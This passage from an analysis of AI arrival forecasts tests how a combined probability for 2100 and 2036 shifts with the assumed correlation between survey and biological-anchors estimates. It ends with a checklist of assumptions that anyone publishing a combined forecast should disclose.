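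Accounting for the economic objection makes the largest legitimate change to the 88%. A reader who gives the objection a 50% chance of being right would lower the figure to 44%, and one who gives it a 20% chance would lower it to about 70%. This adjustment applies only to AI defined by its effect on growth, and only if the 88% does not already allow for economic doubts.

### How sensitive the result is

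The table leaves out growth and recalculates the probability for 2100 at different correlations. Each column after the main case changes one input. Cotra thought anything from about 60% to 90% could be defensible for this century, so one column uses her low figure. The last two columns use the ends of Davidson's range as the common starting point.

| Correlation | Main case | Survey at 50% | Biological anchors at 60% | Common start at 5% | Common start at 35% |
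|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 94% | 93% | 99% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 89% | 88% | 98% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 80% | 79% | 92% | 84% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 72% | 70% | 83% | 79% |
| 1 | 75% | 67% | 65% | 75% | 75% |

A correlation near 1 or of 0 is hard to defend, because the survey and biological anchors share no inputs but may still share errors. As the correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the main-case result falls from 94% to 80%. Doubts about the individual forecasts matter about as much. With a correlation of 0.5, a survey figure of 50% would lower the result to 80%, the same as biological anchors alone.

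Correlation makes a larger relative difference to the forecast for 2036. Davidson's prior for that year is 8%, the survey gives about 20%, and Cotra's best guess was 18%. The combined probability is 39% if the survey and Cotra's forecast are independent, 25% with a correlation of 0.5, and 19% if they overlap completely. That range is wide enough that it could change how urgently someone decides to prepare.

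Anyone who publishes a combined forecast should therefore state:

- the event and the date, and how they adjusted any source that forecasts a different event;
- the probability they took from each source, since Karnofsky's table gives "over 10%" for 2036 where Cotra's best guess was 18%;
- the prior, and whether the sources' own figures already include it;
- which inputs the sources share, and what the result would be without them;
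- the rule they used to combine the forecasts, with the weights and the reasons for them;
- the correlation they assumed, with the results for a lower and a higher one;
- whether they used growth as a forecast, a prior or an answer to an objection;
- any final adjustment they made by judgment, and the figure before they made it.
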